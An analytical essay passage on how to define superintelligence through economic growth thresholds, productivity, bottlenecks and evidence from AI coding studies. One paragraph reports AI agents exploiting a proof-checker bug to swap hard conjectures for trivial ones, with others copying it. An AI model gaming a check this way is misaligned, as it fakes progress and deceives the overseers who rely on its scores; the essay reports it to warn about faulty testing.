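Davidson describes 30% annual growth as ten times today's pace. Because growth compounds, this is a little under nine times as fast, and fitting a century of today's growth into a decade would take about 34% a year. The difference hardly matters in a discussion of the future, but anyone writing a contract should specify whether they mean 30% growth or a tenfold acceleration.

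An economy can also meet a simple 30% growth threshold by recovering from a disaster. If a disaster cuts world output by a quarter, from 100 to 75, and the economy recovers completely the next year, output grows by 33% without any progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, rule this out by requiring output above 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. In this example, output would have to pass 130, so a recovery to 100 would not count.

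A lower threshold is 10% growth a year, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed as the mark of true AGI, and which METR lists among the definitions that focus on economic effects. At that rate, the world economy would double about every seven years, faster than it ever has. But individual countries have sustained such growth, as China did for about three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so 10% global growth would be much more impressive, though still only about three times the usual pace.

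How many systems a threshold of 10% or 30% growth excludes depends on whether AI can cause growth that fast. In simulations by RAND, annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI fully replaced human workers than when it only assisted them. If that is right, even AI that can do everyone's job might never meet a 30% threshold.

### Multiples of past productivity growth

Output can rise because people work more or build more machines, so some economists prefer to measure productivity. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including labor and equipment.

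This is much easier to reach than 30% growth. In the United States, total factor productivity has grown by very roughly 1% a year over the long run, so the threshold would be around 3–5% a year. "At least 3 to 5 times" also gives two thresholds, and an AI that quadrupled productivity growth would meet the threshold of 3 times but not the threshold of 5.

A threshold set as a multiple of average past growth depends heavily on which years are averaged, so a definition needs to name the period. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) put US productivity growth at over 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005, and about half that afterwards. Five times the earlier rate is about 14% a year, and five times the later rate is about 7%.

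Recent growth is far below both figures. Syverson (2026), a productivity economist, examines a rise in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. The new rate is about one and a half times the earlier one, but still below the rate in the decade to 2005.

Total factor productivity could understate AI's effect on the economy. Davidson imagines someone handing out a billion good laptops, then another billion, and so on. Each batch helps less, because there are only so many workers to use them. If AI systems could use the laptops too, that limit would disappear, and output could keep rising as companies built more of both. But national accounts would treat the AI systems' computers as equipment and attribute much of the extra output to the additional equipment. Output might therefore grow explosively with only a modest rise in measured total factor productivity.

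In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues were wary of any single threshold. They listed dozens of indicators, including wages, interest rates, energy use and the number of new industries, and did not expect any of them to show a sharp boundary. They also considered the investor Vinod Khosla's suggestion that AI should be able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, but objected that the list of human tasks keeps changing. We have probably already automated more than 80% of what people did for a living in 1800, and people moved on to other work. Karnofsky avoided this problem by referring to the jobs of 2016, and any definition based on tasks needs a date like that.

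### What "several orders of magnitude" would mean

Bostrom and colleagues wrote of growth rising by "several orders of magnitude", which would be an extreme increase. Starting from 3% a year, one order of magnitude gives 30%, two give 300% and three give 3,000%. At 3,000%, the economy would become 31 times as large in a year, roughly what Morris expected from a century of growth at 3.5%.

Growing 1,000 times faster can mean two things. If the annual percentage is multiplied by 1,000, growth rises from 3% to 3,000%, but the doubling time falls only from 23 years to 74 days, a factor of about 116. If the economy doubles 1,000 times faster, it doubles every eight or nine days and is about seven trillion times as large after a year, which is probably not what anyone meant. For very fast growth, a definition should state the doubling time, since the annual percentage soon becomes hard to interpret.

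The paper's footnote refers to *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson, who divides history into eras by how long the economy took to double. His figures are roughly a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industrial society. The doubling time therefore fell by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second. Another transition of similar size would reduce it to between three weeks and three months, a range that includes 74 days. So "several orders of magnitude" was probably a fair summary of Hanson's view.

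The evidence for the early eras is poor. Davidson estimates that ten thousand years ago output took about 3,000 years to double. Doubling took hundreds of years until 1700, and has taken 20–30 years since 1900. But he considers the early data too uncertain to rule out roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Hanson's eras illustrate well how much growth rates can change, but a drafter should not use them to set a precise threshold.

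The definition requires only timescales "much shorter" than today's, so an AI that brought about 30% growth would probably qualify, even though the definition was written with something ten or a hundred times more extreme in mind.

### A century in a decade

Other writers define the speed condition as an amount of progress in a given time. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past hundred years of scientific, technological and political developments happening within ten. Both imply progress about ten times faster, close to the speedup implied by Davidson's 30% growth.

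The baselines differ, however. Amodei compares AI's progress with what human biologists would have achieved without it, which nobody will be able to observe. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a past century, so there is at least a record of what happened. That record also stays fixed, whereas the pace of "contemporary civilization" can change.

A century of progress is hard to measure, though. Historians would disagree about which inventions of the last hundred years were the most important, and so about whether the next decade had produced as many of equal importance. It is easier to measure how quickly a technology spreads, and Davidson gives two examples. Electrification in Britain and the United States lasted from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone appeared in 1983, cost about $10,000 and ran for half an hour. By 2021, 38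 years later, around 3.5 billion people had smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years.

A definition should also specify when the period it measures begins. A revolution might take only five years but begin thirty years after the AI that made it possible, and "on timescales much shorter" could refer to the five years or to the whole thirty-five. Cotra's version deals with this better than most. On her assumptions, growth of 20% or more would directly follow the development of transformative AI, so the world economy would more than double within four years of that development. A government that wanted time to prepare would care about the delay before the revolution at least as much as the doubling time.

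### A hundred billion dollars in profit

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly chose a much simpler test. Willison (2026), a software developer who has traced the history of their agreement, quotes a report in The Information that the companies defined AGI as systems with the "ability to generate" about $100 billion in profits. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists this figure alongside Karnofsky's threshold of half the world's wages in its survey of what people mean by transformative impact.

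The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have lasted until OpenAI achieved AGI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want AGI declared early, and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. Defining AGI by a sum of profit helps in that situation, because accountants already know how to measure profit.

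But profit is a poor measure of technological progress. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than a thousandth of it. A company could earn that much over several years from advertising or a dominant market position without inventing anything new. Profit can also understate progress. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition might force prices down until customers got nearly all the benefit, and AI could transform medicine while its developers barely broke even. Mustafa Suleyman's test, which Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mention in their 2024 draft, is whether an AI can turn $10,000 into $1 million. It has a similar problem, because one very good trade might be enough to pass.

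The contractual definition did not last. On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27 they announced new terms that replaced the definition with dates, which are much harder to dispute. Microsoft's license would no longer be exclusive and would run through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read those words as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

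### What economic figures leave out

A revolution would show up late in output figures. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, discuss a similar mismatch between what AI seemed able to do and what the statistics showed. Such delays occur partly because companies have to reorganize before a new technology raises their productivity. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a model in which AI supplies abundant genius-level workers. Companies make little use of them at first, because managers have designed workflows so that nobody needs to solve unusual problems.

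When growth rises, it may be hard to tell whether AI is responsible. Syverson notes that the recent acceleration in US growth began while AI investment was still quite small, and at about the same time as a surge in new businesses and job changes when the pandemic ended. AI may have begun to contribute since then, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. A definition that requires AI to cause the growth would have to settle such questions, and economists would probably agree on the answers much less than the threshold suggests.

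Output figures leave out some benefits. Agrawal and his co-editors cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on free goods and on improvements in the quality of personalized services, both of which official statistics tend to miss. If an AI provides for free the tax advice that people used to buy, recorded output may fall even though everyone still gets the advice. Bostrom and his co-authors hoped for advances that include longer lives, greater subjective well-being and deeper self-understanding. A drug that gave retired people ten more healthy years would be revolutionary by most standards, but it might add less to output than a better way of running warehouses.

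Technology and economic output can also advance without each other, as with an AI that revolutionizes only pure mathematics. Davidson accepts that under explosive growth a field such as fundamental physics might progress no faster than today, if other sectors made up for it. The combined definition requires both technological and economic advances, so it needs at least two measures.

A high overall growth rate doesn't prove that the change is broad. Suppose one sector produces 10% of the world's output and the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3%. Total growth would reach 30% if that one sector grew by about 270% in a year. A definition that requires change in "a very wide range of sectors" therefore has to set a threshold for individual sectors, such as output or productivity rising at several times the old rate in most of the main branches of the economy.

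### "Capable of" and "brings about"

All these thresholds can apply either to what an AI has done or to what it could do. Karnofsky used both. His short definition covers AI that "precipitates" a transition, while two parts of his longer one cover AI systems "capable of" doing certain work. He noted that systems able to develop a revolutionary technology without human help might not do so alone, since people working alongside them might develop it faster. He also said that neither definition strictly implies the other.

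If the definition requires the AI to have caused the change, the evidence is public, but a dangerous system that its developer has never released would not qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose the word "potential" for all three of their levels because nobody can be certain in advance what effect a type of AI will have.

Without further limits, though, "capable of" is too broad, because quite ordinary AI might be able to revolutionize many things given enough subsidies, computers and changes in the law. Here too, Cotra's definition is a useful compromise. It is based on the growth rate that would follow if people used the AI everywhere it was profitable. This includes a system still in the laboratory, but not one that costs more than the workers it would replace.

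| Case | Has brought about the change | Would do so if people used it wherever profitable | Could do so under ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap, very capable system that its developer keeps locked away | No | Yes | Yes |
| An equally capable system that costs more to run than human workers | No | No | Yes |
| A system that could remake the energy industry if governments allowed it to build power stations | No | Only if the definition ignores current restrictions | Yes |
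| A fleet of specialized systems that has already raised world growth to 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fleet in the last row meets the change and speed conditions but fails the ability condition, because none of its systems is general. The third row shows that the definition also needs to specify which legal restrictions to assume when judging what is "profitable". If it assumes that current restrictions stay in place, an AI could fail to count as a superintelligence just because a government refused planning permission. It would make more sense to assume the safety and land-use rules that apply to everyone but ignore restrictions specific to AI, since regulators may want to use the definition to decide whether to impose them.

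A drafter could then combine the parts into one definition. An AI would qualify if using it wherever that was profitable under ordinary law would raise world output to at least 130% of its previous peak within five years of the AI's completion, and do so again in each of the next two years. The AI would also have to bring several major technologies into general use in a tenth of the time electrification took, and speed up growth in most of the main sectors. These figures are arbitrary, but people could debate each one separately. The main difficulty would be estimating a system's effects before anyone had used it.

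## Checking whether superhuman ability would bring rapid change

A drafter could skip that estimate if every AI that far surpassed humans were certain to cause a rapid revolution. The ability condition would then be enough, and the change and speed conditions would only describe the consequences of meeting it. But if a superhuman AI could leave the economy growing at its usual pace, the change and speed conditions would exclude it, and the drafter has to decide whether they should.

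### From cheap machines to rapid growth

Bostrom and colleagues sketch a four-step argument: cheap machines replace almost all human labor, including research, then build better machines, speed up other technologies and raise economic growth. They hedge some steps, writing that early superintelligent systems "may" quickly build more advanced ones and that this "might" drive other progress. Each step also needs premises that they do not examine.

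To replace almost all labor, machines must cost less than workers and be able to do physical work. An AI can meet the ability condition without meeting either requirement. Rough figures in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) show how much physical work matters. Workers receive about two-thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which half of that pays for remote cognitive work. In that case, an AI without robots could take over about a third of the economy. It could also design robots, but factories would still have to build them.

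Machines can quickly build better machines only if AI research depends mainly on thinking rather than on chips, electricity or experiments. The machines must also get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

Other technologies will speed up only if a shortage of thinking is holding them back. This is more plausible for software than for forestry, where even a brilliant tree breeder has to wait for trees to grow.

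Finally, growth will rise only if people adopt the new technologies and the sectors that improve remain a large part of the economy. For example, machines made food so cheap that farming is now a tiny part of rich economies, and doubling farm productivity again would barely raise their total output.

Someone who thinks each of these four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument a probability of only 41%. They can therefore find every step convincing and still consistently doubt that the second half of the definition follows from the first.

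### When research speeds itself up

Economists often model research with an idea production function:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, as better microscopes did in biology. If φ is negative, new discoveries become harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

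Dividing both sides by *A* shows that technology's growth rate is proportional to *L*^λ *A*^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances, unless research effort keeps rising. Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, taken from earlier research on the whole economy. With these values, the number of researchers must grow eightfold each time technology doubles to maintain the same growth rate. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

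Humans can't multiply that quickly, but AI systems can. Suppose that *A* measures how efficiently AI software uses computers, and that the number of computers is fixed. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c'\,A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

where *c′* is a new constant that includes the number of computers. Progress now speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as asking whether λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1. That ratio measures the returns to research, or how many times technology eventually doubles each time research effort doubles. With Jones and Tonetti's values it is only a third.

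The table compares three values of λ + φ. In each case technology starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year.

| Years | λ + φ = 0.5, fading | λ + φ = 1, exponential | λ + φ = 1.5, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, here about 17 months. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the last column, the first doubling takes 14 months, the next ten, then seven, then five, and the total reaches infinity after four years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing physical can become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before that. But even if the curve flattened after three and a half years, there would already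 have been a 64-fold improvement.

Nobody knows which column is right for AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several kinds of research that help each other. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

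This result depends on returns to research that nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists remaining work that includes estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and measuring returns to research when the economy is not growing steadily, which would be the case if machines suddenly replaced all human researchers.

### Growth from more machines

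Economic growth could also rise without an intelligence explosion. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it by itself.

If machines did all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output, so twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. The economy would grow as fast as its stock of machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that 20% of output goes into investment, that capital is worth 2.5 times annual output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. If those figures held under full automation, the stock would grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is no faster than the world economy grows now. To grow 20% a year,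 the economy would have to invest over 60% of its output, or each dollar of capital would have to produce about three times as much.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect the machines to improve. They argue that once people are no longer essential to production, growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. They assume enough energy and other hardware to go with the computers. They also assume AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, which is more than the ability condition requires.

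### Weak links

Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly point to bottlenecks. The best-known version of the argument is in Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which calls them weak links. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, and then a person has to decide which matrix to invert next. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Jones's essay and includes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after a seal failed, however well the other parts worked.

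Suppose that a process takes 100 days. AI makes 90 of them instantaneous and does not affect the other ten. The process now takes ten days, so it runs ten times faster, and no improvement in the AI's performance on the first 90 days' work can make it any faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

With *p* at 90%, an AI that is 100 times faster than people makes the whole 9.2 times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast only raises this to 10. Also automating half of the remaining ten days would raise it to 20. So beyond a certain point, becoming adequate at the remaining tasks helps much more than becoming even more superhuman at the same ones. This is another reason for the ability condition to require at least professional skill in the AI's weakest fields.

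A tenfold speedup would still fit a century of progress into a decade. A 10% bottleneck is therefore only just compatible with that version of the speed condition, and a 20% bottleneck would limit the speedup to fivefold.

Jones and Tonetti apply a similar calculation to the whole economy. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *p* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

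$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is ½, automating 90% of the economy raises output tenfold, as in the example of the 100-day process. Output rises only 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and a thousandfold if σ is 0.75.

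They calculate that infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by about 2% if σ is ½ and by less if σ is 0.3. For all cognitive labor, which is a third of the economy, the gain would be about 18% if σ is 0.3. That is remarkably small, but the formula holds everything outside the automated tasks fixed. In practice, many of the people whose jobs disappeared would look for other work. If all the workers and equipment moved to the other two-thirds of the economy, that part would have 50% more resources, and total output would rise by nearly 80%.

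Machines may never take over some tasks. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. A machine far more capable than humans could probably negotiate the deal, but people may watch athletes simply because they are human. If such tasks make up 5% of the economy and AI becomes infinitely productive at the rest, output rises 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

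But a limit on the size of a revolution does not limit its speed. Three years of growth at 30%, as in the draft definition above, would raise output by a factor of 2.2, well within a limit of 3.6. The economy could meet that definition and then grow very slowly. How quickly AI takes over the first 95% of tasks matters more than the limit.

### How quickly automation might come

Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation from history. They find that machines in US businesses since 1950 have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues this pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. In their other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth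 then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in this scenario become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical figures depend heavily on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks had been automated and when, a step they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their paper is also a preliminary draft.

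Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Critics also dispute the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a growth model whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier.

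A more basic problem with using these scenarios to draft a definition is that they extend past rates of automation into the future, and none starts from the assumption that an AI far beyond human ability has already arrived. Such an AI could take over a large share of cognitive tasks at almost the same time. The slow scenario is therefore partly a forecast that no AI will meet the ability condition soon, and it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if one did.

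### Experiments and adoption

Even if an AI could do all the thinking in a field, physical processes would limit how fast the field advanced. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can speed up a chemical reaction much, and that new organisms and weather systems are too complex to simulate accurately for long. An AI might propose a thousand theories in an afternoon and then need years of experiments to find out which are true.

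How much this matters varies between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist, argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a drug takes three years to design and seven years to test, instant design would only cut the total from ten years to seven. But scientists could test more drugs at once, if they could find enough patients. Fewer trials could also fail. If half of all candidates succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs. So a field could make more progress each year even if a bottleneck fixes how long each project takes.

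The next thing to check is how quickly people would adopt AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. On this view, Genewein and colleagues write, AI may have profound effects but none larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt.

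This is a strong objection to any claim that AI will transform the economy as soon as a laboratory finishes it. The objection is weaker when the AI is superhuman, because it could help redesign the factory or run a new company with no old habits to change. But the AI can't make a hospital trust it or a parliament repeal a law.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis requires AI to keep improving at an accelerating rate for a long time. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its supporters have not provided the evidence it needs. He expects progress to slow because of bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas.

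Thorstad may well be right about sustained acceleration, but the combined definition does not require it. An AI could raise growth to 30% for a few years, meet the change and speed conditions, and then run into every limit he describes. His criticism applies mostly to the "several orders of magnitude" that Bostrom and his co-authors had in mind.

### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that they do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. In the 100-day process, if AI can't speed up 10% of the work, the maximum speedup is 10. If AI then automates half of the remaining work each year, the maximum doubles each year, to 20 and then 40. Bottlenecks end this doubling only if there is some fixed set of tasks that AI never learns to do.

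Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 review gave the definition of explosive growth based on previous peak output, start from increasing returns to scale. If an economy doubles its factories and workers, it should produce about twice as much with the same methods. But it also has twice as many researchers, and anyone can use a new idea without using it up, so the methods improve and output more than doubles. The number of workers has been harder to double than the number of factories. If AI can do their work, the economy can use its extra output to build more AI workers as well as more factories, which raise output further.

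Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that people will always want some goods from other people, which Bostrom and his co-authors mention as the exception to full automation. This preference would stop machines from taking over the whole economy, but output of everything else could rise a great deal first, by an amount that again depends on σ. If 5% of the economy stays with people, total output could rise 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but they do not think anyone should be highly confident about it.

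These replies work well for an AI that can do nearly every job, and much less well for one that is brilliant at science and mathematics but can't do manual work such as fitting pipes.

### Obstacles on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow or stop progress from AGI to ASI, along with something that might counter each one. They treat how large each obstacle is as an open question. The combined definition raises a slightly different question, covered in the last column, of whether an obstacle would still matter once an AI had met the ability condition.

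| Obstacle | What might counter it | Would it still slow change after superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Synthetic data, simulations, data from AI's own activity | Only by slowing further improvement |
| Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient methods, new infrastructure | Yes, by limiting how many copies can run |
| Large neural networks are not enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help | No, because developers would already have solved it |
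| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers | Yes, in every field |
| AI can't form concepts beyond those it learned from people | Large groups of AIs, learning directly from the physical world | Perhaps, if the AI qualified only through speed and numbers |
| Nobody can test superhuman AI quickly and reliably | AI-assisted testing, open-ended goals such as scientific progress | Yes, because people would not know which results to trust |
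| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition | Yes, especially if they restrict its use |

The shortage of training data and the limits of neural networks are therefore mainly reasons to expect superintelligence to arrive later. They have little bearing on whether it would bring rapid change once it existed.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that the growing difficulty of research is perhaps only a minor obstacle. Training 18 times as many human chip researchers would take years, whereas running about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher might take hours if its owner moved computers from other work, or weeks if the owner had to install new ones. They add that the copies would still need to run experiments.

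The conceptual obstacle is harder to assess. They think a modern AI model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would have no calculus and no concept of universal gravitation. If today's methods have this limit, an AI could be superhuman at using existing ideas without producing the new ones that a technological revolution might need.

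Automatic testing can fail badly. In one reported case, researchers gave a group of AI agents increasingly hard mathematical conjectures to prove in a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. If a developer let AI agents improve themselves against a faulty test, their scores could rise very rapidly without any real progress.

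### Evidence from programming

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is very good at writing code and programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use, so conditions there were unusually favorable for them.

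The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's monthly output before and after they started, and subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effects of anything that influenced everyone at once.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its doubling only in the tenth month. The researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI, a factor of 1.46 in their main estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The 1.46 estimate is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random, and two stricter methods gave increases of only about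 14% and 18%, with the 18% figure not statistically significant.

The bottleneck appeared in code review. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mostly by automating review as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, though this is only a rough sign that quality held up. In this case AI removed much of the bottleneck it had created, as Davidson and his co-authors would expect.

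The gains were also much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the gap. Still, the result fits the idea that AI is most useful where people can organize the work around it.

Pull requests can rise faster than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose 2026 study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Under the bottleneck formula, if AI made coding 2.8 times faster and changed nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and selling it. The real share may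 differ, because 180% is the top of a range.

Both studies measured AI as a tool for programmers, so they can't show what would happen if AI also chose the products and ran the companies. They are much better evidence about the premises of the argument for rapid change than about superintelligence itself. They show that a large increase in one kind of cognitive output can produce a much smaller increase in what reaches customers, and that even a company eager to use AI can need most of a year to adjust.

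### "And", "or" or one condition alone

The case for rapid change is strongest for AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work, at low cost. For AI that is superhuman only in thinking, rapid change is plausible but far from certain. The change and speed conditions therefore add a real restriction, and how a drafter joins them to the ability condition matters.

If the argument from ability to rapid change were completely sound, every AI that met the ability condition would also meet the change and speed conditions. A definition that joined the conditions with "and" would then cover the same systems as the ability condition alone, so the drafter could delete the other two. A definition that used "or" would cover the same systems as the change and speed conditions alone.

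Superhuman ability might not bring rapid change, so a definition that requires both would exclude a superhuman AI whose effects are held back by bottlenecks. This is acceptable in a scenario meant for considering both together, but it is a poor choice for a safety rule. Jones says that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one link. His example is an AI with superhuman software engineering ability that helps a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This could happen while economic growth remained at 2%.

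A safety rule should probably use the ability condition alone, or join the conditions with "or" if it is also meant to cover upheaval from less capable systems. But a rule with "or" would apply to a group of specialized systems that together transform the economy, and these may need quite different rules from a single superhuman system. A forecast of economic growth or a plan for unemployment can use the change and speed conditions alone, because a worker who loses a job to AI has the same problem whether or not the AI is superhuman.

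A drafter who has to keep "and", perhaps because a treaty or an earlier law already uses it, could add a presumption that any AI meeting the ability condition is capable of rapid change unless its developer can identify the bottlenecks that would prevent it. The developer might show, for instance, that new power stations take many years to build, but would find it much harder to show that this delay would also hold back medicine, education and software.

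## Judging whether a given system meets the definition

Before a developer can make that argument, someone has to judge whether its system meets the ability condition. People are already asking this about real systems. After AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence was beginning.

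### A procedure

A judge could work through five steps.

1. Fix the unit. It could be a single model, a model with tools such as a web browser and a proof checker, or a fleet of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on a stated number of computers.
2. Write down the bar for each element, with a date, before looking at any results.
3. Test each element separately and mark it met, partly met, unmet or undecided. "Partly met" means that the system clears the bar in some fields and misses it in others. "Undecided" means that there is too little evidence to say.
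4. Record the evidence for each mark: who ran the test, how many tasks it had, which people the AI competed with, and how many attempts and how much computing the AI needed.
5. Combine the marks. One element that is unmet or only partly met is enough to exclude the system. If none fails but some are undecided, the verdict is undecided.

The fifth step can save a lot of work because a judge can start with the element the system is most likely to fail. For example, a judge can rule out a chess program without forecasting growth.

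The first step is harder than it looks, as the Riemann proof shows. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found the proof together. By his account, he steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude clearly supplied something important, since mathematicians had failed for 167 years without it. But plenty of other mathematicians were using AI by then, so Alpöge's guidance may have been important too.

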